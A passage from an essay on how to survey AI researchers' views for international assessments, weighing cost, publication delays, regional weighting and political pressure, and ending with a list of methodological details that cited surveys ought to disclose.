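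Climate scientists are easier to survey in one respect, because the IPCC publishes the names of its authors. In 2024 the *Guardian* wrote to 843 lead authors and review editors of recent IPCC reports, and 380 (45%) replied. That is three times ESPAI's response rate, from a short list of people with a strong interest in the subject. But governments and the IPCC had chosen these scientists, so the survey resembles a poll of the UN panel more than a poll of AI researchers.

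### Cost, delay and pressure

Cost is the weakest of the objections. If the 29 countries that nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* shared the $115,500, each would pay about $4,000. Translation, staff and following up with people who didn't reply would add to that, perhaps doubling or tripling it, but the total would still be small for a group of governments. Paying $100 to each respondent from a random sample of 4,000, as the forum commenter proposed, would cost $60,000 at a 15% response rate, but it would bring in only about 600 replies, or 100 per region if the organisers divided them equally.

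Delay is a more serious problem. ESPAI's main fieldwork in 2023 took ten days, and AI Impacts published the results within about three months. The results of the next round, in 2024, did not come out until September 2026, although AI Impacts had said on 31 October 2025 that they would come "soon". O'Donovan's team closed its survey in July 2024 and dated its paper March 2026. Building a list from a dozen sources and testing five translations could add another year the first time.

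On questions where forecasts change quickly, a perfectly balanced survey published two years late could be further from current opinion than an unbalanced one from last month. ESPAI's combined forecast for HLMI, for example, moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, more than the 11-year gap between people educated in Asia and everyone else. A slow, careful survey makes more sense for the general extinction question, where the average answer moved by less than three points between 2022 and 2024.

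Organisers could build the list and translations once, update them every year and send a short questionnaire whenever an assessment was due. They could also publish the main percentages within weeks and leave the analysis for a later paper. The delays after the 2024 fieldwork had nothing to do with representativeness, so a better design wouldn't prevent them.

The lack of agreed figures for each region's share of the world's AI researchers is a smaller problem than it seems. A result for respondents working in Latin America, for example, doesn't depend on that share. The world figure does, but the effect is easy to calculate. If estimates of China's share run from 10% to 30%, and researchers there are ten percentage points more likely to hold a view than researchers elsewhere, going from the low estimate to the high one raises the world figure by two points (0.2 × 10). With a gap of 25 points,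 it would rise by five. An organiser can publish the world figure under both a low and a high share so that readers can see the difference.

Better sampling can't correct for political pressure. Researchers may avoid criticising their government's or employer's plans for AI, and more replies from people who are holding back would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Weighting can increase the error. If one in ten respondents in a region that counts for 35% of the total hid a worry, the world figure for that worry would be 3.5 points too low.

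A local partner may reassure respondents if it is a university they trust, or worry them if it answers to a ministry. The organisers may have little choice of partner where the law requires foreign surveyors to work through a licensed local firm, as it does in China. They could at least leave out questions about named governments, let people skip any question, and report how often people in each region did so. If a third of respondents in one country skip a question, that is useful information even if the answers from that country are unusable.

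Surveying company staff raises the same difficulty. If an employer forwards the invitation, staff may assume that it will see their replies, but if the organisers use personal contacts instead, they can't say whom the respondents represent. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make researchers' views harder to hear. An assessment can help in a way that AI Impacts can't, because a government that already asks frontier labs for information could also ask them to let an independent organisation survey their staff.

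### What a survey should disclose

Until someone runs a survey like this, assessments will have to quote the ones that exist. The American Association for Public Opinion Research publishes standard definitions of response rates, and O'Donovan's team names the one it used. Any survey that an assessment cites should disclose:

- the population it is meant to describe, and the list of people the organisers used
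- how many people they invited, how many replied, and how many answers they analysed for the question cited
- the dates of the fieldwork and the languages of the questionnaire
- the number of respondents by country of work, country of first degree and type of employer, including those who didn't say (495 of O'Donovan's respondents gave no country, so the 8% from China could mean about 300 people or about 340)
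- the exact wording of the question, with the results for every version of it
- any weights, the population shares behind them, and the unweighted result
- what the organisers found out about people who didn't reply
- who paid, and what the funder could influence (Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but the organisers say it had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting)
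- where other researchers can get the anonymised answers
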